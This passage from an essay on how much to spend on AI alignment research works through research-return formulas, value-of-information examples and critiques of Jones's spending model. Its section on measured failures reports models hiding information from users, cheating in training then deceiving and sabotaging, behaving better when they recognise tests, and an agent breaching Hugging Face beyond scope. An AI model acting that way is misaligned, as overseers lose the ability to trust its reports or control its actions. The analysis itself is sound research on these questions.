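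where *g* is yearly growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate, and *x / y* is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States they use 1.8 percent, 5 percent and 2.7 percent. A permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 0.018 / 0.05 = 36 percent of a year's income today, and dividing by 0.027 gives $13.3 for each dollar spent.

The formula attributes all growth in income per person to research, so Jones and Summers adjust it. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to $8.1. If new ideas also need new equipment, it falls to between $4 and $5.3. Including the value of longer lives raises it to $15.8 under cautious assumptions. They settle on about $5 as a conservative figure and think $10 or even $20 is plausible. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has adapted their method to compare causes, though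 its analysis gives reasons to doubt that faster innovation should be society's main priority.

At $5 to $13.3 per dollar, AISI's £27 million would return between £135 million and about £360 million. The formula would give the same estimate for £27 million spent on better batteries, because it uses an average across all research. Jones and Summers argue that the next dollar may earn nearly as much as the average one, since investors are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. That is a reason to spend more on research in general, but it doesn't help funders choose between alignment and batteries.

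The formula also leaves out catastrophes. In the imagined country without research, incomes stop growing but never collapse. If alignment research prevented a disaster, growth would continue at 1.8 percent, and the national accounts would record the cost of the research without any gain from it.

### What a decision gains from better evidence

Value-of-information analysis measures research by how much it improves a decision. Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, explain how health researchers use it to choose between studies. The value of perfect information is

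E[max B(d, θ)] − max E[B(d, θ)]

where *d* is the choice, *θ* is the unknown fact, *B* is the net benefit, and *E* is the average over everything that might be true. The first term is the average result if the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the result of the best choice with present knowledge.

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to deploy an AI system that manages prescriptions. A sound system would save the service $100 million. A system with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to conceal its own mistakes, would cost it $900 million. The service estimates an 8 percent chance of such a flaw, and not deploying would neither save nor cost it anything.

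Without more evidence, deploying is worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = $20 million on average, so the service deploys. If it knew for certain whether the system was sound, it would deploy only a sound one, which is worth 0.92 × 100 = $92 million on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 92 − 20 = $72 million. No real test is perfect, so suppose alignment researchers develop one that catches 75 percent of flawed systems and wrongly fails 10 percent of sound ones.

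| Test result | Chance that the system gets this result and is sound | Chance that it gets this result and is flawed | Contribution of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 82.8% | 2% | +$64.8 million |
| Fail | 9.2% | 6% | −$44.8 million |

The service should now deploy only after a pass. That policy is worth $64.8 million, so the test is worth $44.8 million. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) gives a rule for trials of AI systems in companies. Under that rule, a funder should pay for the test if it costs less than $44.8 million or if there is another stated reason for it. Ten health services facing the same decision could share the test, which is a good argument for public funding because none of them would want to pay for the benefit to the other nine.

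Information has no value if it can't change the decision. This test therefore has value only when the chance of a flaw is between about 1.5 and 29 percent. At 0.5 percent, the service would be right to deploy even after a failed test, because nearly all failures would be false alarms, and at 50 percent it would be right to refuse even after a pass. The test also has no value if the developer intends to deploy regardless of the result, which is a serious possibility while companies are racing each other.

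The test's value also depends on the size of the possible loss. If a flaw could cost $900 billion, a pass would still leave a 2.4 percent chance of disaster, so the service should refuse whatever the result, and the test is again worthless. To be useful, it would have to miss fewer than about one flawed system in 870. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a similar position, that alignment researchers must establish what a system cannot be made to do, so the 0.1 percent of cases it fails are more informative than a score of 99.9 percent.

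For most tests of AI systems, nobody knows the equivalents of the 75 and 10 percent. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, calls for research on how to compare what an evaluation reveals with the burden of running it.

Value-of-information analysis also covers only part of the field. A training method that halved the chance of a flaw, from 8 to 4 percent, would raise the value of deploying from $20 million to $60 million even if nobody learned anything about the particular system. To credit alignment research with that $40 million gain, a funder needs evidence that alignment methods reduce failures.

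### Measured reductions in failures

Some of the clearest evidence comes from results that Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then tested them in a wide range of situations for covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

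Two months later, researchers at Anthropic described models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then began to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, it still cheated, but it misbehaved 75 to 90 percent less in other situations.

Anthropic has also built filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. In tests in early 2025, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A 2026 version refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and used about a fortieth as much computation as a simpler filter. The filters stop users from misusing a model, so they count as alignment research only in the sense that they enforce the developer's intentions.

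These are large reductions, but models may behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that their trained models recognized tests more often and that recognizing a test made covert actions less likely, so test recognition may explain part of the improvement. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which models refused more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks after extra training on texts that describe evaluation procedures. In the prescriptions example, if flawed systems recognized the test and it caught only 30 percent of them, the test's value would fall from $44.8 million to $12.4 million.

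Models can also break rules they understand. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026, one wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

None of these results measures a change in the chance of catastrophe, though some published figures appear to. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Gan assumes in the model that safety research reduces danger, and describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgments.

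### The argument that alignment can't be solved

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues that alignment has no clear target. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. If researchers infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can call almost any harm misalignment. This objection is strong against aligning AI with "human values" but weaker against making systems do what their developers and users intend. Großmann accepts that researchers can test a system against a target they fix in advance.

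He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment even with a clear target. Checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can carry out any computation, the general problem is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer every time. Rare failures also add up, since a million tasks at o3's rate of 0.4 percent would include 4,000 covert actions. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower because the researchers chose situations likely to provoke such actions.

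These mathematical results concern guarantees across all cases, and Großmann says they don't rule out success on narrower problems. Programmers face similar limits when they verify ordinary software, yet verification still removes many errors. A funder estimating returns needs to know whether research lowers the risk, and research can do that without providing a guarantee.

Großmann's remaining argument, that aligned systems can still cause harm together or through their effects on institutions, matters more for a budget. In one study he cites, organizations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. If half of a 1 percent risk of catastrophe came from causes like these, research that removed a tenth of the misalignment risk would cut the total by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1. Großmann agrees that alignment research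 gives useful insight into how models fail, but he wants money spent now on making institutions more resilient. Nobody has measured how much such spending would reduce the risk either.

### Whether the research speeds up AI

Alignment research could do harm if it helps developers build more capable systems sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that unsafe systems are hard to use for automated research, so alignment problems may now be holding back progress.

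Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, accounts for a comparable harm when estimating returns. He calculates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He then subtracts deaths from engineered pandemics that faster science might bring forward. The benefits of science still exceed the harms unless the new dangers add more than about 0.15 percent to yearly mortality, and the forecasts he uses are well below that. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on the value of the long-run future and on whose forecasts he uses, because the experts' estimates of yearly extinction risk are 140 times the superforecasters'. He leaves out AI, partly because large companies, rather than academic science, drive its progress.

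A similar calculation works for alignment. Suppose the risk is 0.05 percent a year over 20 years, or 1 percent in total, and research cuts the yearly risk by a tenth but brings dangerous systems forward by one year. People then face 21 years at 0.045 percent, or 0.945 percent in total. The extra year cancels almost half of the benefit, and a little over two extra years would cancel all of it. A £27 million programme is very unlikely to speed up AI by a year, but it is also unlikely to cut the risk by a tenth, so whether it reduces the total risk depends on the ratio between the two effects.

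Better control over AI systems may also help people who want to misuse them. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) warns about censorship, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of such risks. Neither paper argues for stopping alignment research.

A funder could try to screen out projects that mainly advance capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would measure the correlation between progress on each project's goal and general capability, and pay only for projects whose correlation is below a set limit. A correlation can't show that a project speeds up capabilities progress. The limit would also tend to exclude work with large commercial benefits. Training from human feedback might well have failed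 the test, although a funder counting sales would have ranked it near the top.

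## Calculating how much spending the risk would justify

Even without evidence of how much alignment research lowers the probability of a catastrophe, a funder can calculate the break-even risk reduction. This is the smallest cut in that probability that would make a given sum worth spending.

### Break-even sums

If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a country, the formula is

break-even cut = cost / (population × value of a statistical life)

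For $1 billion of American money:

1. Divide the cost by the value of preventing one expected death: $1 billion / $10 million = 100 deaths.
2. Divide by the population: 100 / 340 million = 0.00000029, or about 3 in 10 million.

The $1 billion costs each American about $2.94, and each American's own chance of dying falls by 2.94 in 10 million.

| Spending | Deaths it must prevent on average | Break-even cut in the risk | Share of a 1 percent risk |
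|---|---|---|---|
| £27 million (about $36 million), the Alignment Project | 3.6 | 1 in 94 million | 0.0001% |
| $1 billion | 100 | 3 in 10 million | 0.003% |
| $2.1 billion a year for 20 years | 4,200 | 12 in a million | 0.12% |
| $310 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP | 31,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| $310 billion a year for ten years | 310,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 9% |

The average rule gave alignment research $2.1 billion at a 1 percent risk over 20 years. To be worth that much, the research would have to remove a little more than a thousandth of the risk.

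The break-even cut in risk also depends on whose lives the funder counts. Britain has about 69 million people, so at the same value of life, the British government would need a cut nearly five times as large as the US government would to justify spending $1 billion. A funder who counted all 8 billion people would need a cut of only 1 in 80 million.

### Jones's model

A break-even calculation can show that a particular sum is worth spending, but not which sum is best. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the best sum. He starts from Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it threatened, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim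 that 4 percent was the right amount, so he builds a model to find the right amount for AI.

The model follows one representative person through a period of ten years. This person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest. At the end of the period an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximize

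u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *V* is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and *β* discounts the future by 1 percent a year. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on mitigation does as much good as it would have done if the person had consumed it. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three factors:

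s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation.
- *η* is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending. Jones guesses that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size, so *η* is 0.01.
- *δ* is the risk, which he takes as 1 percent.
- *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180.

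Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8 percent. In his July 2025 slides, Jones instead used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, which gives the same result. By August he had returned to the original values.

For the full calculation he needs the whole curve that relates spending to risk, and he assumes this one:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αx)

Jones sets the risk without any spending, δ₀, at 1 percent, and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it (φ = 0.5). The constant α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk, and he chooses it so that spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. That lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. He also reduces the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 122, to account for discounting and for a 40-year-old having ten fewer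 years left when the catastrophe comes.

With these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large, or to 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

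Jones then ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

### A problem with the units

In Jones's baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, but this costs about four times what the reduction in risk is worth at $10 million a life. The spending comes to about $134,000 per person and cuts the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending one year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut the risk by 0.25 points on Jones's curve, which is worth $25,000 per person.

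The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period to 1, so one year's GDP is 0.1, and he uses this scale to calculate how effective spending is. But he enters the value of life as 180, its value in years of consumption, when it should be 18 in ten-year units. The model therefore overvalues each life tenfold relative to the money spent to save it.

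By Jones's test, any spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by the value of the lives it could save is greater than 1. At baseline, the product is 3, using rounded figures. With the value of life in ten-year units, it is 0.3 (or 0.42 without the rounding), so the best amount to spend is nothing.

The correction is easy to apply to his other results, because the condition depends only on the product of the risk and the value of life. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. So the 15.8 percent that Jones reports for a 1 percent risk applies instead to a 10 percent risk.

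| Assumptions | Best share of GDP a year, model as written | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1 percent risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2 percent risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| One year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk, not 50 | 12.5% | 0, though only just |
| Baseline, plus one future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| 5 percent risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10 percent risk | 40% | 15.8% |

Jones tests ten variations on the baseline that give no weight to future generations, and the best amount falls to zero in all of them. In the random simulations, consistent units would raise the share of runs with zero spending from 33 percent to roughly 85 percent, and the average would fall from 8.1 percent of GDP to about half a percent, which is still about $150 billion a year. Nearly all of that comes from the minority of runs in which the risk is high and spending is very effective at reducing it.

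Later versions have the same results. Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same assumptions and state explicitly that spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, reported average spending of slightly more than 8 percent of GDP and zero spending in about a third of runs. Both figures match the draft.

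The error doesn't affect the argument that opens Jones's paper. If a life is valued at $10 million, Americans should be willing to pay up to $100,000 each to remove a 1 percent risk of death, or about 5 percent of GDP a year over 20 years. But this is the most they should pay to remove all of the risk, and no one offers a way to do that.

### The shape of the curve

With consistent units, the justified spending in the model is zero at a 1 percent risk and becomes positive at about 2.4 percent. A funder who believes AI researchers' median estimates would still conclude that very large sums are justified, while one who believes the superforecasters' estimates would spend nothing.

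That second conclusion is much less secure than it looks, because it depends on the shape of Jones's curve. He sets the slope by guessing what spending a full year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would achieve, and the effect of the first billion follows from that guess. On his baseline curve, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1.2 in 10 million, less than half the cut needed to break even, so each dollar returns about 40 cents.

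But the first billion in a small field probably does far more good than the average billion out of $30 trillion, since it pays for the most promising projects and the best people. The three-factor formula allows for this if the elasticity stays at 0.01 whatever the level of spending. In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) gives an estimate of just over $100 million for the world's spending on AI safety in 2024. Starting from that level:

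1. One percent more is $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years.
2. It cuts a 1 percent risk by 0.01 percent of its size, which is 1 in a million.
3. That prevents 340 expected American deaths, worth $3.4 billion.

Each extra dollar returns about $340 instead of 40 cents. On this curve, the best total spending is a little over $300 billion, or about $30 billion a year for ten years. It would lower the risk only from 1 percent to about 0.94 percent.

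Both curves use Jones's guesses and the same 1 percent risk, yet one justifies no spending and the other about $30 billion a year. The measured reductions in deception and cheating in current models don't help in choosing between the curves. Jones acknowledges the lack of evidence. In his slides, he calls the value-of-life argument incomplete without an estimate of how effective mitigation is, and he ends the July version by asking what evidence there is.

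His more modest claim holds up better after the correction. In the August slides, he concludes that it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP. To break even, that sum would have to cut the risk by 3 in 100,000, but on his baseline curve it would cut it by about 1.2 in 100,000. The spending would break even if the risk were 2.5 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the money were two and a half times as effective as he assumed.

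### The case that doesn't depend on future people

Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction mainly because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say this is the wrong argument to give a democratic government. Many voters don't share the premise, and the argument would justify more spending than any electorate would accept. If a government valued a trillion future lives at $10 million each, it should give up an entire year's GDP to lower the risk of extinction by 3 in a million.

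They argue instead from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive today. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people and take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. For full-scale nuclear war he gives 5 percent. They then convert these to a risk for one American:

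1. Combine the three risks, treating them as independent: 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17 percent over a century.
2. Convert to a decade, assuming a constant risk: 1.85 percent.
3. Multiply by the chance that a given person is among the dead, which is at least 5 billion out of 9 billion: 1.03 percent.
4. Subtract the people who will die of something else first: about 1 percent.

That is roughly ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade. The same calculation for AI alone gives a risk of about 0.55 percent, so eliminating it would be worth about $55,000 to each American.

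The AI part is probably the weakest. Ord's 10 percent is a probability of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Like the AI researchers' survey answers, it could include futures without mass death, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as mass death. They also acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than later, which would matter a great deal for AI.

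A risk of 0.55 percent is well below the 2.4 percent at which Jones's corrected model starts to justify spending. Shulman and Thornley can still be right, because they look for specific cost-effective measures and don't need to know what $30 trillion would achieve. For pandemics, they can name better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, and safer laboratories, among others. Engineers and doctors know roughly how these work. Alignment researchers have fewer such measures, and those they have come from tests on models much weaker than the ones people worry about.

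They add that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one guided by concern for the distant future. In Jones's model with consistent units, however, caring about a single future generation raises the best amount of spending at a 1 percent risk from nothing to 2.7 percent of GDP, about $800 billion a year. When the risk is low and the money isn't very effective, whether any spending is justified can therefore depend on whether future people count.

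### A planner who can refuse the technology

In Jones's model, AI arrives whatever anyone does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, instead consider a planner who acts for all of humanity and can choose not to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They compare a future in which such AI shares human goals and makes everyone rich with several in which it takes control and humanity dies out, either immediately or later. They find that the planner would pay large amounts to reduce the risk of extinction even when the risk is low, and may prefer not to build the AI at all if the risk can't be reduced to zero.

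The result has one exception, which concerns how much good extra wealth does. Most economists assume that each additional dollar matters less as people get richer. If the benefit of wealth also has an upper limit, no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything, but without a limit, a sufficiently rich future can outweigh the risk. In an earlier model that Jones summarizes in his slides, the acceptable risk depends heavily on how people value extra wealth. In that model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People whose satisfaction rises by the same amount each time their income doubles would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2 percent or less, or about 25 percent if AI also halved death rates from disease.

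Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk, even in the exceptional case, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. But willingness to pay is only an upper limit on what is worth spending. A household might be willing to pay $50,000 to cure a relative's illness and still be right to spend nothing on a treatment that doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion also requires evidence that research lowers the risk at a low enough cost, the same evidence Jones lacks.

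They also define alignment more broadly than AISI does, as an AI system having goals compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind, and they think that training on human feedback won't be enough to align transformative AI. A funder who accepted their spending estimate would have to spend the money on a harder problem than making systems do what developers and users intend.

### Mitigation and research

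Jones's *x* covers anything that lowers the risk. In the Covid-19 comparison, it consisted of output lost because people stayed at home, and very little of it was research. In his slides, he suggests slowing AI development while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine. He has also proposed taxing the specialized chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

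Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, makes the same point as a criticism in his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops, he argues, so spending on mitigation is hard to separate from decisions about the technology. He suggests climate change as another comparison, with more predictable trends than AI, and puts US spending on mitigating and preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

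Most of a sum this large couldn't go to research. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over six times NIH's budget. At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 per grant, it would pay for about half a million projects every year, while AISI received about 800 applications. A lot of money could be spent on computing power, but few people would know how to use the computing power. A research funder would misread Jones by taking 1 percent of GDP as its own target, and so would anyone who divided his sum by present research spending to measure how neglected the field is. Impatient_Longtermist does something close to this, concluding that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the world spent on AI safety in 2024.

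Spending that much could even do harm. One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse, and would worry that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. A chance of harm can easily change the result of a break-even calculation because the cuts in risk are so small. Suppose a $1 billion program has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in a million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 2 in 10 million, which is below break-even, even though the program would probably lower the risk by more than three times the required amount.

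Lashkari also asks how a planner should act when the probabilities are unknown. One answer from economics is to choose the option that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. Applying this rule to the size of the risk increases spending, because the worst case is a high risk. But the worst case for effectiveness is that money achieves nothing, and the best choice is then to spend nothing.

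### Cheaper ways to save lives

Another reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post notes that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. Jones's calculation uses $10 million per life, 2,000 times as much, and the charities' results are far more certain. A funder could save 200,000 lives by giving these charities $1 billion. To save as many lives on average with the same money, counting everyone in the world, alignment research would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000. At $10 million per life, a reduction of 1 in 80 million would be enough to justify the spending.

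Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the official value of a life and count American lives. That fairly describes US agencies and explains why the calculation might persuade them. But the reply doesn't answer the objection for a funder that counts lives everywhere. Such a funder could reasonably put most of its money into malaria and vaccines until those opportunities ran out.

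The comparison matters even for a purely national funder. A government can use the $10 million figure to decide whether society should give up some consumption for a safety measure, and so whether to raise more money. But a research agency with a fixed budget has to take any new money for alignment from another program. If its next-best program prevents an American death for $2 million, then $1 billion spent on alignment has to prevent 500 expected deaths to do as well, five times the number needed to break even at the official $10 million value.

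### What governments have been willing to pay

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts that the official value of life predicts what governments will spend. Road safety mostly protects the people who pay for it, whereas a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, including countries that contributed nothing. Chevalier estimates the value of life implied by American spending on defense against asteroids, which has the same feature:

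1. The yearly risk of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States is about 2.4 in a million, and she assumes that the program halved it.
2. Over ten years, that is a cut of 12 in a million, or about 4,100 expected American deaths prevented.
3. The program cost at most $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million for each death prevented.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person with ten fewer years to live. The estimate is rough. About 40 percent of the yearly risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy one city, and Chevalier counts each of these as if it would kill the entire population. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But she counts only ten years of benefit from a reduction she describes as permanent, and counting more years would lower the value again.

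If the American government valued lives lost to AI at $0.75 million each, the reduction in risk needed to justify spending $1 billion would rise from 3 in 10 million to about 4 in a million. Chevalier doesn't suggest using that value. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging small probabilities, in which case low spending would be a mistake rather than a preference. She expects the right amount of spending to be harder to judge for AI than for asteroids, because the probability is subjective and voters can't easily tell whether policymakers are spending enough. Countries also profit from developing AI, so some might take more risks if the United States slowed down, offsetting some of the benefit of American spending.

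## Dividing a budget among uncertain lines of research

A break-even calculation tests one program at a time, but a public funder has to divide a fixed budget among many. If the funder ranks the programs, it knows which to fund first but not how much to give that one before funding the next. A portfolio rule sets how much each line of research gets, usually by moving money between the lines until the last dollar does equal good in each.

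### An example with three lines

Suppose a funder has $1 billion a year for diabetes, pandemic preparedness and alignment. It pays for the best projects in each line first, so returns fall as spending rises. A simple curve for the return on the next $1 million is

return = r / (1 + x / k)

where *r* is the number of DALYs that the first $1 million prevents, *x* is the spending so far in millions, and *k* is the spending at which the return has halved. The values of *r* and *k* here are invented.

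| Line | r | k | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 60 | 300 | $600 million |
| Pandemic preparedness | 80 | 100 | $300 million |
| Alignment | 40 | 100 | $100 million |

With this division, the next $1 million would prevent 20 DALYs in any of the three lines, so moving money between them would gain nothing. Pandemic preparedness has the best first projects but gets half as much as diabetes, because its returns fall three times as fast. Alignment ranks last but still gets $100 million, because its first projects do more good than the 600th million spent on diabetes.

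Divided among all three lines, the budget prevents about 33,600 DALYs a year. Spending it all on pandemic preparedness, the line that ranks first, would prevent only 19,200. Small mistakes in the division have little effect on the total. For example, if the funder left out alignment and divided the money between the other two lines, the budget would still prevent 32,800 DALYs a year, 2.5 percent less than with all three.

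A return of 40 DALYs assumes that alignment research works a little. At a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over 20 years, AI's expected burden is 6.8 million DALYs a year, and the $100 million would have to remove about 0.04 percent of it. If research removes the same share of the risk whatever its size, *r* rises and falls with the probability:

| Chance over 20 years | Diabetes | Pandemic preparedness | Alignment |
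|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $669 million | $331 million | $0 |
| 1% | $600 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| 5% | $287 million | $161 million | $552 million |

Alignment starts to receive money when the risk reaches about 0.46 percent. That threshold is above the median superforecaster's estimate and below the median AI expert's, after converting both to 20 years. The allocation also depends on how fast returns fall. If the field has so few good researchers that its return halves at $20 million instead of $100 million, alignment gets only $22 million at a 1 percent risk.

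Economists don't know the true curves for any of these lines. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) supports the general assumption that returns fall. *Theoretical research without projects* (2018) cites evidence that a country's citations rise almost in proportion to its research spending, which suggests that returns fall slowly, at least for whole countries. If returns fall that slowly, the best division would come much closer to giving everything to one line.

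### A funder that tried it

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a non-profit that funds vaccine research, used a portfolio analysis in 2018, described in *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2021). CEPI had about $140 million for 16 projects that would have cost $390 million in total. Each project was developing a standard process for making vaccines quickly against a new virus. The processes were of five types, including RNA and DNA vaccines.

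Reviewers estimated seven probabilities for each project, including the chances that its vaccines would be safe and that manufacturers could make enough of them. They multiplied the seven to get the project's chance of success, so a project that scored 80 percent on all seven would have a 21 percent chance.

Gouglas and Marsh valued a portfolio by the chance that at least one project of each type would succeed, weighted by how much 48 experts valued that type. Each additional project of a type therefore adds less. If every RNA project has a 30 percent chance of success, the first adds 30 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, the second 21 and the third about 15. If the experts valued both types equally, a project of an unrepresented type with a 20 percent chance would be worth more than the third RNA project. The formula treats failures as independent, so it probably still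 overvalues the extra RNA projects, which could all fail for the same reason.

The best portfolio differed from a simple ranking by chance of success per dollar, but it had only a 54 percent probability of being preferred to the runner-up. The analysis was therefore better at ruling out poor combinations than at choosing between good ones. *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas and Marsh, 2019) reports CEPI's earlier analysis, which scored 18 vaccine proposals individually.

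### Floors under uncertainty

A funder unsure whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent or 5 percent could guarantee alignment a minimum sum, or floor. In the three-line example, alignment should get nothing if the chance is 0.1 percent, and a floor of $50 million would then prevent about 780 fewer DALYs a year than spending nothing on alignment. If the chance is 5 percent, the same floor would prevent about 7,200 more. The floor is therefore worth having if the funder thinks the 5 percent figure has more than about a one in ten chance of being right.

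If a funder is willing to state this chance, it doesn't strictly need a floor, because averaging the two probabilities already gives alignment some money. Floors are more useful to a funder that would otherwise act on its single best guess, or whose members can't agree on one.

Such a funder can also use minimax regret, the economists' name for limiting the worst regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible choice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a formula for two options, A and B, when the decision-maker knows only a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* for the return on each:

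share for B = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

Suppose $1 million prevents between 15 and 25 DALYs if spent on diabetes and between 0 and 40 if spent on alignment, however much the funder spends. The split that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice gives alignment (40 − 15) / [(40 − 15) + (25 − 0)], or 50 percent. The funder can then fall short by at most 12.5 DALYs per $1 million, compared with 25 if it puts everything into either line. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) analyses this loss from having to choose a single option. Because returns don't fall with spending in this example, the whole case for splitting the money comes from uncertainty.

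Maximin, a more cautious rule, compares options only by their worst outcomes and would put the whole budget into diabetes. Minimax regret favors new fields more, but its result again depends on the ends of the range. If alignment's upper limit rises from 40 to 100, its share of the budget rises to 77 percent. Manski claims only that such rules lead to reasonable choices, not optimal ones, and notes that they leave out possibilities nobody has listed.

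A funding floor also has a practical justification, because a field without money produces no evidence about its returns. A funder that waits for that evidence before funding the field may wait indefinitely.

The main objections to floors concern their later effects. If ten fields each had a floor of 5 percent, the funder could no longer weigh half of its spending against other uses. Researchers would have a reason to relabel their work to qualify, and a small field might have to fund weak proposals to spend its money. An end date would help, but NIH's record suggests that fields with money tend to keep it. These problems grow with the size of the floor, and some researchers have proposed giving safety as much as a third of AI research budgets.

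### Dividing computing power

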